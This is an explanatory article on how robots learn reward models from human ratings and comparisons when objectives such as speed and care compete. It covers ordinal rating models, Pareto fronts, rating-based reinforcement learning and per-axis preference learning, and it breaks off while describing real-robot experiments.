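# Learning from human ratings of several competing objectives in robot tasks

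## What the robot learns, what people rate, and how objectives compete

In learning from human ratings, a person watches a robot attempt a task and scores the attempt, and a learning algorithm uses the scores to change how the robot behaves. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, using a number called the reward, which measures how well each trial went.

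People rarely judge a robot on a single quality. Someone who has a robot lay the table wants the cutlery in the right places, the plates unbroken, no knife pointing at a guest and the job done quickly. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same list. Each such quality is an objective, and objectives compete when improving one makes another worse. For example, a robot that works faster is often less careful.

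### Trajectories, policies and rewards

When a robot arm carries a full cup of coffee across a kitchen, it is at each instant in some state *s*, which includes its joint angles and speeds and the cup's position, and it takes an action *a*, such as a motor command. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T). The robot chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps the current state to an action or to a probability for each possible action.

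Ordinary reinforcement learning presupposes a reward function r(s, a), usually written by an engineer, which assigns a number to every step. Adding up these numbers over a trajectory gives the return:

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy whose trajectories have the highest average return, guided only by the reward function. If an engineer rewards quick delivery of coffee but doesn't penalize spills, training can produce a robot that delivers quickly and spills the coffee.

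### Why people judge the behaviour

Putting the coffee into the formula is hard because the engineer has to decide how many seconds a spilled drop is worth, and whether a surge that reaches the rim without going over should count at all. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes how engineers in practice adjust the reward by trial and error until the robot behaves acceptably. The resulting formula may still reward the wrong thing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight sanity checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), defining a valid reward function for many real problems is as hard as solving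 them.

An engineer could drop the formula and reward only success, with 1 if the cup reaches the table and 0 if it does not. A slow, careful robot and a fast, reckless one would then get the same reward. The reward also doesn't show whether a robot halfway through a task is getting closer to the goal or undoing its earlier work. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this gap as the reason for the recent interest in rewards that track progress.

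Another way to avoid writing the formula is demonstration, in which a person steers the arm and the robot infers the reward from what the person did. This works if people demonstrate nearly as well as possible. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), they seldom do, because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints to coordinate and human attention is limited. Most people could see that a robot nearly spilled a full cup of coffee, even though few could steer a seven-jointed arm smoothly while it held the cup.

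People can compare two trajectories and say which is better, or they can rate a single trajectory with an absolute score. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed people one trajectory at a time and asked them to score it on a fixed scale, which might run from "very bad" to "very good". Ratings let people report that two trajectories are both poor, which they can't do by only choosing the better one. But ratings are noisy, since the same person may score the same trajectory differently on another day.

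### The learning loop

A reward model takes the place of the hand-written formula. It is a function fitted to human judgements that predicts how good a trajectory is, overall or on each objective. Metz and colleagues describe the process around it as a cycle, which for the cup goes as follows:

1. The robot carries the cup with its current policy.
2. A person watches and rates the motion, once for quickness and once for care.
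3. The learning algorithm refits the reward model so that its predictions agree better with the ratings collected so far.
4. The algorithm improves the policy by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's predictions as the reward, and the robot goes back to the first step with the new policy.

A policy may need many thousands of practice motions, more than people can realistically rate. A reward model fitted to a smaller set of ratings can score those motions instead. In a study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people gave 100 ratings for each simulated robot task they took on, and the reward models fitted to those ratings supplied the reward for all later practice. The participants rated their workload 2.05 on average, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

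A rating covers a whole motion, while reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for every step. White and colleagues therefore had the model predict a reward for each step, then summed the predictions with discounting. Fitting adjusts the step rewards so that the totals are high for motions people rated highly and low for those they rated poorly. The ratings don't identify which moment lowered the score, but if jerky starts appear mostly in motions with low ratings for care, fitting will tend to lower the predicted reward for jerky starts. With two objectives, the model makes two predictions for each motion. The model can be a neural network or a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

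Christiano and colleagues built an influential early version of the loop that used comparisons instead of ratings. As the survey *No Free Checker* (2026) recounts, they trained a reward model on people's choices and, over repeated rounds, used its predictions to train a policy. Torne and colleagues also work in rounds, adding each new policy's attempts to the trajectories that people judge next. Repeated rounds matter because judgements of early, clumsy motions may be of little use for evaluating later ones. An arm that has barely begun to learn spills coffee, so the first ratings mostly separate bad attempts from worse ones. Once it stops spilling, finer differences start to matter to the person watching. Torne and colleagues expect the qualities that people name to change as the policy improves.

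Kharyal and colleagues call the repeated loop the online setting. In the simpler offline setting, a person rates a fixed collection of trajectories, the algorithm fits the reward model to the ratings, and the policy trains against that model with no further human input. The designer no longer has to decide how often to ask for ratings or which motions to show. But nobody corrects the reward model when the policy produces motions unlike any in the collection.

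Errors in the reward model carry through to the policy. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, to score videos of simulated robot tasks from 1 to 5. They saved versions from different stages of its training and used each one to reward a policy. Across three tasks, the versions that predicted unseen scores more accurately produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. A learned five-level score also trained policies about as quickly as a learned continuous one, which gives some support for asking people to rate from 1 to 5. The scores measured only progress on the task, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a policy when its reward model scores quickness accurately but care poorly.

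### Four motions, two scores

Suppose the arm has carried the cup to the table in four ways, and a person has rated each one.

| Motion | Quickness | Care | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, slow | 1 | 5 | none |
| B, moderate | 2 | 3 | none |
| C, fast | 5 | 1 | none |
| D, hesitant | 1 | 3 | A and B |

Each motion now has a vector of scores with one entry per objective, such as (1, 5) for A. Unlike single numbers, vectors cannot always be ranked. The order is clear when one vector dominates the other. A vector **x** dominates a vector **y** if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ on every objective *i* and xⱼ > yⱼ on at least one objective *j*. Motion A dominates D because it is equally quick and more careful, and B dominates D because it is equally careful and quicker. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since each is better on one objective.

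The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates, meaning that switching to another option cannot improve one objective without loss on another. Here it consists of A, B and C. The front depends on which options are available. If the robot discovered a motion with scores (4, 4), B would drop off the front, while A and C would stay.

Both situations occur with real liquid. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) made a robot arm holding an open container of water stop suddenly, and measured the stopping time and the greatest tilt of the water's surface. They compared a controller that predicts sloshing with one that only smooths the braking. At one point of the arm's path, with water 60 mm deep, the predictive controller took 0.99 seconds and let the surface tilt by 5.0 degrees, while the other took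 0.72 seconds and let it tilt by 26.4 degrees, so neither was better on both measures. At another point, where the arm was moving mostly downwards, the predictive controller was better on both, taking 0.68 seconds with a tilt of 5.7 degrees, compared with 0.70 seconds and 8.9 degrees. In their model of the liquid, sideways acceleration tilts the surface directly, while vertical acceleration only strengthens or weakens an existing tilt, which probably explains why limiting the tilt didn't slow the stop there.

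At that second point, with the water 100 mm deep, the predictive controller took 0.70 seconds with a tilt of 5.0 degrees, and the other controller took 0.69 seconds with a tilt of 8.3 degrees. Under the strict definition, that difference of 0.01 seconds is enough to keep the predictive controller from dominating. A person rating quickness from 1 to 5 would almost certainly give both stops the same score, and the predictive controller would then dominate. Whether an option lies on the front can therefore depend on how finely people score it.

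### Priority and imbalance

Dominance rules out D but can't settle the choice among A, B and C. That choice depends on priority, which is how much, or in what order, the person wants the objectives to count. Someone with a toddler underfoot will want A, while someone whose cup has a lid may prefer C. A designer who needs a single number per motion has to pick a scalarisation, a rule that turns several scores into one. Any such rule builds in some priority, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

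Engineers have long written priorities into robots deliberately. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) describes classical prioritised control, in which a robot pursues secondary goals only through movements that don't disturb critical goals, such as balance or obstacle avoidance. A mistaken priority can lead to a much worse policy, because the best policy may change sharply with the weights on the objectives. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, link the size of that change to how strongly the objectives conflict.

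Imbalanced learning is unequal progress across objectives that comes from the data or the training method, not from the person's wishes. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) traces one form of it to weighting every data point equally, which is standard when robots learn by copying demonstrations. The robot then learns the common movements and often ignores the rare ones. A reward model that minimises its average error over all ratings can have the same problem. If 95 of 100 rated motions are about equally careless, the model can achieve a small average error on care without learning what a careful motion looks like.

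The two problems can produce identical behaviour. If the finished robot carries the cup like C, its owner may have wanted speed and training worked, or the owner may have wanted care and the reward model never learned to recognise it. Raising the weight on care will not repair that model, because it only gives a bad prediction more influence. More ratings of care will not help if the problem is that the designer gave care too little weight. A robot that settles on D is easier to diagnose. Anyone who values care gets more of it from A, and anyone who wants only speed gets more from C, so no priority makes D the best choice and, if the ratings are right, something went wrong in the learning.

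In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used separate numbers for an objective's priority, meaning how much a simulated teacher wanted it, and its coverage, meaning how reliably the teacher's demonstrations expressed it. In one scene, a simulated arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The four objectives were distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and how upright the cup stayed. Setting an objective's coverage to zero removed it from the demonstrations without changing how much the teacher wanted it. The robot then discarded its inferences about the objectives it judged neglected and asked for comparisons aimed at them. Over 20 configurations, in this scene and another with a stove, its reward after five comparisons was 13.0% higher than that of a standard method that kept the misleading inferences.

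Twelve people then answered the robot's questions in the coffee scene, and the experimenters gave all of them the same four goals. The robot recovered the intended reward better when it started from the corrected belief, and also when a message told people which objective it was unsure about. Because everyone had the same goals, these gains came from the way the robot asked and learned. However, one participant was not sure how much to prioritise the named objective over the others. In simulations with a single neglected objective, robots that used such messages improved at first and then got worse. The answers increased the weight on that objective but gave no information about how to balance it against the rest.

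## What a single rating tells a robot

A person watches a robot arm carry a cup once and gives the motion a 4 for care. To train a reward model on that 4, its designer has to make an assumption about how people turn what they see into a number. The assumption determines how serious a mistake it is to predict a 3 or a 1 instead, and so shapes the reward the robot later tries to maximise.

### A number, a class or an ordered category

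The simplest assumption is that a rating is a quantity. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats ratings this way, using whole numbers from 1 to 10. The designer can then fit the model by regression, which keeps the squared error (prediction − rating)² small. A prediction of 3.5 for a motion rated 4 has a squared error of 0.25. Regression treats the steps of the scale as equal, so going from 1 to 2 represents the same improvement in care as going from 4 to 5. But a person might give a 1 for an empty cup, a 2 for a half-empty one, a 4 for a ripple and a 5 for a still surface. The steps would then be unequal, because going from 1 to 2 saves half a cup of coffee while going from 4 to 5 only removes a ripple.

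Classification makes no assumption about the size of the steps between ratings. It treats the five ratings as five labels and predicts a probability for each. Its usual loss, the cross-entropy, is −log of the predicted probability of the label the person chose. An ordinary classifier also ignores the order of the labels. If the person chose 5 and the model gave 5 a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 whether the model put the other 0.9 on 4 or on 1.

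Ordinal regression uses the order of the ratings without assuming how far apart they are. It assumes that the person's impression lies on a hidden continuous scale and that the person reports which of five intervals it falls into. *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) combined this threshold model with Gaussian processes, and later work on robots has used it.

### Thresholds on a hidden scale

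Let *f* be the hidden value of a motion for care. The person's impression is *f* plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Four thresholds, b₁ < b₂ < b₃ < b₄, cut the hidden scale into five intervals, and b₀ = −∞ and b₅ = ∞ close off the ends. The person gives rating *k* when the impression lies between b₍k−1₎ and b_k, which has the probability

P(rating = k) = Φ((b_k − f)/σ) − Φ((b₍k−1₎ − f)/σ)

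Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With f = 0, σ = 1 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the probability of a 3 is Φ(0.5) − Φ(−0.5) = 0.69 − 0.31, or about 0.38. The table also includes a better motion, and the original motion rated by a stricter person whose thresholds are all 1 higher.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
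| f = 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| f = 0, stricter person | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With this much noise, a person who rates the f = 0 motion twice gives it the same score about 27% of the time. Halving σ raises the probability that this motion gets a 3 from 0.38 to 0.68.

Fitting the model means finding hidden values that make the observed ratings likely. A motion rated 3 probably has a hidden value near 0. A rating of 5 suggests a value above 1.5 but sets no upper limit, so one motion rated 5 may be much more careful than another without the ratings showing it. A Gaussian process adds the assumption that similar motions have similar hidden values, so a rating of one motion also informs the estimates for similar ones.

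No number of ratings can distinguish a strict person watching good motions from a lenient person watching poor ones, because adding 1 to every threshold and to every hidden value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The designer therefore has to fix something by assumption. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) fixed the thresholds and the noise in advance, partly because estimating them during learning can take a lot of computing. It also replaced Φ with a similar S-shaped curve that allows for more surprising ratings, and the new curve performed better.

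Li and colleagues tested their model on people walking in a powered exoskeleton, a robot worn around the legs. Three people without disabilities each rated 40 gaits as "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and the last ten ratings served as a test. Most predictions were within one category of the person's rating. That standard is lenient because a model that always predicted "neutral" would meet it for every rating except "very bad", and the researchers left out gaits that their model predicted to be very bad. They list the high noise in the ratings as a limitation.

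### How people use a scale

People place their thresholds differently. When Kharyal and colleagues let their eight participants choose how many rating classes to use, the number ranged from 4 to 12, and some people put only one trajectory in a class. Participants also often gave different ratings to trajectories that the simulator's own reward scored about the same. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) examines how much harder ranking becomes when each person's thresholds are unknown, and concludes that a fine-grained ranking takes far fewer comparisons than ratings.

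Thresholds can also move while one person is rating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that absolute feedback generally depends on the current policy, which serves as an implicit baseline. A motion rated 4 for care when the arm usually spills may be rated 2 once spills are rare. A reward model that assumes fixed thresholds will then treat the later motion as worse. Kharyal and colleagues allow for such shifts by changing the classes during training. They divide poor trajectories finely at first, then merge the lower classes into one when better trajectories appear.

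Tiredness may have a similar effect. White and colleagues expect fading attention and fatigue to make ratings less consistent over a session, but left measuring this to later work. The ordinal model can represent a tired person with a larger σ if the designer lets σ change over time.

### Ratings against comparisons

The hidden scale also gives a formula for comparisons. If the person prefers whichever motion made the better impression, then

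P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f_A − f_B)/σ_c)

where σ_c is the noise in the comparison. The thresholds have dropped out, so a strict person and a lenient one who see the same difference between two motions give the same answer. The price is that the absolute level drops out too.

Li and colleagues point out that a choice between two options carries at most 1 bit of information, while a rating with *r* categories carries up to log₂ *r* bits, or 2.3 for a five-point scale. But if hidden values are normally distributed with the same spread as the noise, a rating carries less than half a bit about the motion's value, however many categories the scale has. Extra categories can also add noise, because people find them harder to use consistently.

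Li and colleagues expect ratings to be noisier than comparisons, as does Bıyık, because rating consistently requires people to remember everything they have seen, while a comparison involves only two motions. In their simulations, Li and colleagues set the noise parameter between 0.1 and 0.3 for ratings and between 0.02 and 0.06 for comparisons. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, turned ratings of exoskeleton settings into comparisons and gave each rating half the total weight of a direct comparison. In both studies, the researchers chose these figures rather than measuring them.

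The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons take less effort than ratings. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* cites studies in which comparisons were less demanding, less biased and more consistent over time, but White and colleagues' participants described comparisons as more demanding. The task probably matters, since choosing between two nearly identical clips of a running robot is harder than calling both "good".

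People may also judge by different standards in the two formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had annotators score language models' answers from 1 to 7, once singly and once in pairs. The two sets of scores were inconsistent about which answer was better in 58% of 500 comparisons. The study attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities when they see two answers together. For the cup, a single overall rating might mostly reflect spills, while a direct comparison of two spill-free motions might depend on speed.

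A designer can use both ratings and comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) proposes starting with ratings, to separate good items from bad ones with little effort, and gradually shifting to comparisons to rank the good ones.

### Stars or choices for a real robot

In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on a physical robot. Thirty people taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to play cup-and-ball, which involves swinging a ball on a string and catching it in a cup. One group rated every attempt from one to five stars, and after every ten attempts the algorithm moved to their average, weighted by rating. The other group watched two attempts and chose the better one, which became the starting point for the next pair. Teaching ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts.

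The robot learned faster from choices, but the two groups also used different algorithms. The researchers therefore ran each algorithm 30 more times with no human teacher, using cameras to measure how close the ball came to the cup.

| Source of feedback | Attempt with the first catch, on average | Share of attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| People, stars | 36.0 | 18% |
| People, choices | 18.9 | 30% |
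| Cameras, distances as scores | 24.1 | 25% |
| Cameras, closer attempt chosen | 27.9 | 19% |

With people, both differences were statistically significant. With cameras, the algorithm that used scores caught the ball significantly more often, but the difference in the first catch was not significant. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people were better at choosing than at rating. Their evidence is good, but the cameras supplied exact distances while people had only five stars, so some of the star group's disadvantage may come from the coarse scale rather than poor judgement.

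Interviews suggest that shifting standards were another cause. Six people in the star group said they had changed how they rated, and nobody in the other group said this. Several had given five stars when the ball came close to the cup, then reserved five stars for catches once the robot had managed one. In the ordinal model, their threshold for a 5 rose partway through, but the algorithm still treated every 5 alike. Two people said they had raised their ratings to motivate the robot. Neither group found its task significantly harder or less satisfying than the other did, so people's impressions gave little warning that stars were working less well.

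### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White and colleagues developed their method in 2023 for neural-network reward models. They rescale the predicted return of each trajectory to a number *R* between 0 and 1, and divide that range with boundaries B₀ = 0 ≤ B₁ ≤ … ≤ B_n = 1, where *n* is the number of rating classes. The predicted probability of rating *i* is

Q(i) = exp(−c(R − B₍i−1₎)(R − B_i)) / Σⱼ exp(−c(R − B₍j−1₎)(R − B_j))

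The constant *c* controls how sharply the probabilities change with R. When R lies between the two boundaries of a class, the product of the brackets is negative, so the exponent is positive and that class gets the highest probability. With five equal intervals, c = 30 and R = 0.7, the probability is 0.62 for a rating of 4 and 0.19 each for ratings of 3 and 5. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ log Q(given rating).

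The method sets the boundaries between ratings from the data. If a person gave 60 of 100 motions a 1, the first boundary goes midway between the 60th and 61st lowest predicted returns. This adjusts for a strict rater, but it can't distinguish strictness from a set of motions that really were bad.

In the main test, 20 people each spent 30 minutes giving ratings, with only two rating classes, and 30 minutes giving comparisons for one simulated robot. Ratings led to similar or better behaviour than comparisons did on the two tasks with a measurable reward. People averaged 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, but each comparison covers two clips, so they judged more clips per minute when comparing.

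More rating classes did not always help. With computer-generated ratings, five or six classes worked better than comparisons for a simulated walker, but a four-legged robot performed worse as the number of classes rose. When one of the researchers rated a running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight.

Kharyal and colleagues object that this loss pulls all trajectories with the same rating towards one return, the midpoint of their interval. The formula does this for the middle ratings, but it pulls trajectories rated 1 or 5 towards the ends of the range. In both cases, the loss tends to erase differences that the person may have seen but had no way to report.

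Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, uses only the order of the rating classes. It takes one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and minimises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three motions are rated 0, 1 and 2 and the model swaps the lowest two, the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. When the order is right, the loss is zero, no matter how far apart the returns are. Kharyal and colleagues proved that, if the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the person's reward, a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it places every higher-rated trajectory above every lower-rated one. Real ratings do contain errors, but policies trained with R4 on the eight participants' ratings still learned faster and reached higher returns on both tasks than policies trained with the 2023 loss.

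### Classification and regression together

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2023 method by treating each rating as both a class and a number. "Multi-task" in the title refers to these two ways of predicting one rating. The method does not separate objectives such as quickness and care.

The classification loss, L_CE, is the cross-entropy from 2023. For regression, the method first turns the rating class *y* into a target reward,

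target = log(1 + α Σₜ y)

where the sum adds *y* once for each step of the clip. With α = 0.5, the value in the experiments, and a clip of ten steps, classes 0 to 4 become 0, 1.79, 2.40, 2.77 and 3.04. The logarithm keeps large values from dominating the training, but it also builds in a spacing that nobody asked the person about. The top two classes end up only 0.27 apart, while the bottom two are 1.79 apart. The regression loss, L_reg, is the squared difference between the predicted return and this target. The full loss is

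L = L_CE/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L_reg/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂

Training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ along with the reward model. A large λ reduces the weight on its loss, and the log term stops λ from growing without limit. For a given loss, the best λ² equals that loss. If L_CE is 0.5 and L_reg is 2, the weights 1/(2λ²) settle at 1 and 0.25, so the part that currently fits the ratings better gets more weight.

The team tested the method in six simulated environments. The smallest, balancing a pole on a cart, took 5 numbers to describe its state, and the largest, controlling a four-legged robot, took 78. They tried two to six rating classes, with 2,000 ratings and ten runs for each setting. The joint method consistently beat the 2023 method. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even though PPO received the environment's true reward. Learned weights did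 better than fixed equal weights or either loss alone in most settings, with small exceptions on the pole and a two-legged walker.

Wu, White and colleagues motivate their method by suggesting that people both classify and measure when they rate, but all the ratings in their experiments came from a program that applied hand-set cut-offs to the true reward. The results support the joint loss as a training technique but don't show whether it describes how people rate.

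The researchers say they added regression because cross-entropy ignores how close a 3 is to a 4. That is true with an ordinary classifier, but the 2023 formula does account for closeness because it computes every class probability from a single return. In the example with R = 0.7, the loss is 1.7 if the person gave a 5 and 11.3 if the person gave a 1. The improvement may therefore come from something else, such as a smoother training signal.

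### Turning scores into comparisons

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people score whole trajectories from 0 to 10, and the algorithm derives comparisons from the scores. It can compare any scored trajectory with any other, so 300 scores yield 44,850 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, since one careless score affects 299 of them.

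To limit the damage, the method treats a pair as weaker evidence when its scores are close. The training target for "the higher-scored trajectory is better" is 1 − α/2, with α = 1/(|s_A − s_B| + 2)². A gap of 5 points gives a target of 0.99 and a gap of half a point gives 0.92, so even a pair with very close scores counts as fairly strong evidence.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four simulated robot tasks, with a program giving the scores. Their method matched or beat PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons, although PEBBLE received more than three times as many comparisons as their method received scores. Each comparison covered two 50-step clips and each score covered an episode of up to 300 steps, so a person would have had to watch a similar amount of footage for both methods. When the researchers added moderate noise to the scores, the adjustable targets worked better than fixed ones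 on both tasks tested. With heavier noise, the adjustable targets helped on only one of the two.

The researchers built an interface for human raters that shows four previously scored trajectories next to the new one and lets people revise old scores. This gives people a fixed reference, which might reduce drift in their scoring. A few people each gave about 300 scores to train a simulated arm to press a button, but the researchers didn't test the interface without the reference trajectories.

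### Asking how sure the person is

A scale can also measure how strongly someone holds a preference. In *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two options they preferred and how confident they were. They fitted a single Gaussian process to both kinds of answer, using one likelihood (a formula for the probability of an answer given the hidden values) for the choices and another for the confidence ratings.

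The ordinary ordinal formula doesn't suit confidence, because a person can be very sure that A is better or very sure that B is. What matters is the size of the difference, |f_A − f_B|. The model divides the possible sizes into intervals, one for each confidence level, and makes level *i* less likely the further the difference lies from its interval:

P(confidence = i) = exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the distance to the interval and is zero inside it. With cut points at 0.5 and 1 and a difference of 0.7, the low, middle and high levels have probabilities of 0.32, 0.39 and 0.29. The method learns the cut points from the data.

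The only participant in the robot experiment, an author of the paper, watched pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, chose the more natural walk in each pair and rated their confidence from 1 to 3, giving 472 responses. Over 100 random splits into training and test data, the model that used the confidence ratings predicted the test choices more accurately than the model that used choices alone. Results from one author show that the method can work, but not how often it would.

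In a second experiment, five people felt pairs of 3D-printed surfaces, said which was rougher and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. The confidence ratings generally improved the model's predictions for four of them. The fifth gave a 9 in 48% of trials and at least a 7 in 84%, which left the model little information for placing the lower cut points. Wu, Sanders and colleagues suggest calibrating people's use of the scale first, and perhaps asking for confidence only early on, since the extra question adds effort to every trial.

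## One overall rating or a separate judgement for each objective

A person who can give a motion only one number has to combine quickness and care before answering. If the person averages the two, the slow, careful motion A (1 for quickness, 5 for care) and the fast, careless motion C (5 and 1) both get an overall 3. The robot then has equal evidence for two opposite ways of carrying a cup.

### What one verdict hides

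If the overall rating is the average of a motion's scores for quickness and care, a 3 fits any pair of scores that adds up to 6, such as (1, 5), (3, 3) or (4, 2). A reward model can sometimes recover the missing detail from many ratings. If some quick motions spill and others don't, the difference between their overall ratings shows how much the spill mattered. But this only works if the qualities vary independently. If every extra point of quickness lowers care by a point, a person who weights them equally gives every motion a 3, just as someone who gives no weight to either might.

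An overall score also reflects the person's priorities when they gave the rating. With separate scores, the robot can recalculate the overall score once it is given or infers new weights. If care later counts for 80%, A gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 and C gets 1.8. The robot couldn't calculate these from two overall scores of 3.

Single comparisons have the same weakness. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can fit all the answers from colour alone, and may then score a small red box higher than a large blue one.

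Their remedy is to ask for a short reason with each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ, while a trained network turns the trajectory into a vector φ. The reward is the inner product φ·θ. The method splits it into a part that lies along the stated reason and a remainder:

r_reason = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ)/‖ψ‖²,  r_rest = φ·θ − r_reason

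Training makes r_reason account for the person's choice. One version also pushes r_rest to be equal for the two trajectories, so that colour isn't credited for the choice. In simulated tests that swapped the colours after training, the reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the methods it was compared with. But a reason usually covers only one quality, so the robot has to guess how the motion did on the others.

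### A push that changes two things

Assigning credit is also difficult when people correct a robot by hand. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, let people push an arm while it carried a cup and treated each push as evidence of what they wanted. The robot's reward was a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from the table and its angle. A push bends the planned trajectory ξ_r into a new one, ξ_h, which the method takes to be the trajectory the person intended. Their All-at-Once rule then updates the estimated weights θ:

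θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Here Φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along a trajectory ξ, and α sets the size of the update. Someone who pushes the cup down may tilt it by accident. Suppose the push raises a feature for closeness to the table by 0.4 and lowers one for uprightness by 0.2. With α = 1, the update raises the weight on closeness by 0.4 and lowers the weight on uprightness by 0.2, even though the person only wanted the cup lower.

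The One-at-a-Time rule updates only the feature that changed most, here closeness to the table, and treats the other changes as accidents. In simulation, a noisy teacher who tended to pull the cup towards their own body had to correct the All-at-Once robot for an average of 5.24 timesteps and the One-at-a-Time robot for 3.56. The two rules performed identically when the simulated teacher pushed perfectly.

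Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. When the cup's height and angle both needed correcting, One-at-a-Time learned weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it did better on the angle but significantly worse on the height, likely because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the rule updated the weight for angle and discarded the information about height. People felt they had fewer mistakes to undo with One-at-a-Time, but how long and how hard they pushed did not differ significantly between the two rules.

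Under both rules, the robot has to guess which objective the feedback concerns, which it could avoid by asking about each objective separately. In this study, the robot also already knew the relevant features.

### Freeform Preference Learning

Torne and colleagues ask for a separate judgement of each quality and can let people choose which qualities to judge. In their method, Freeform Preference Learning, an annotator watches videos of two complete attempts side by side. For each quality, called an axis, the annotator picks the better attempt or marks the two as equivalent, rather than rating each attempt.

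Annotators can find it hard to choose the better of two attempts overall when each does better on a different objective. For example, when a robot moves toast from a tray to a plate, one attempt may use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while the other uses the spatula but drops the toast. The annotator can easily judge hygiene and plating separately.

For the toast task, annotators named their own axes in free text before choosing between attempts. They compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. Many labels, such as "speed" and "fast", meant much the same thing, so training a separate reward model for each would have split the data into small pieces. Torne and colleagues trained one vision-language model that receives the name of the axis as text along with the video. It scores the attempt so far at each moment, and the sum of these scores is the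 reward r(τ | l) for trajectory τ on axis l.

The model learns from the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of comparisons:

P(τ₁ beats τ₂ on axis l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(τ₁ | l) − r(τ₂ | l)]))

Training minimises the cross-entropy, summed over the axes that the annotator judged for each pair. If A's reward for care is 3 higher than C's, the formula gives a 95% chance that the annotator picks A on care. For the same pair, the difference for quickness can be −3. With a single overall axis, an annotator who weights care and quickness equally would pick each motion about half the time, and the model would learn a difference near zero.

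The policy then learns by imitating all the recorded attempts, good and bad. Its instructions include each attempt's scores on a chosen set of axes, measured in standard deviations from the average. Of the four cup motions, A would be labelled −0.8 for quickness and 1.4 for care, and C would be labelled 1.7 for quickness and −1.4 for care. After training, the user can ask for 1.7 for quickness and 1.4 for care together, which none of the four motions achieved. Whether the robot can do this depends on the physics and on how well the policy generalises.

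Torne and colleagues tested this kind of recombination in a simulation where the robot had to quickly put a nut on the right-hand one of two pegs. The initial data contained fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy succeeded every time on the right peg and took about 35% less time than policies trained on overall choices. It also succeeded every time on the left peg when the researchers changed the requested scores.

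The experiments also included a real arm trained on four tasks: setting a table, plating toast, folding shorts and putting a cube into a requested bowl. Two baselines used only imitation. One learned from the initial demonstrations, and the other also learned from the robot's own successful attempts. Two more baselines used the same kind of policy as Freeform Preference Learning but learned from overall choices between attempts. One had the same number of pairs as Freeform Preference Learning, and the other had more pairs so that the number of answers was equal. Each method had 20 trials per task.

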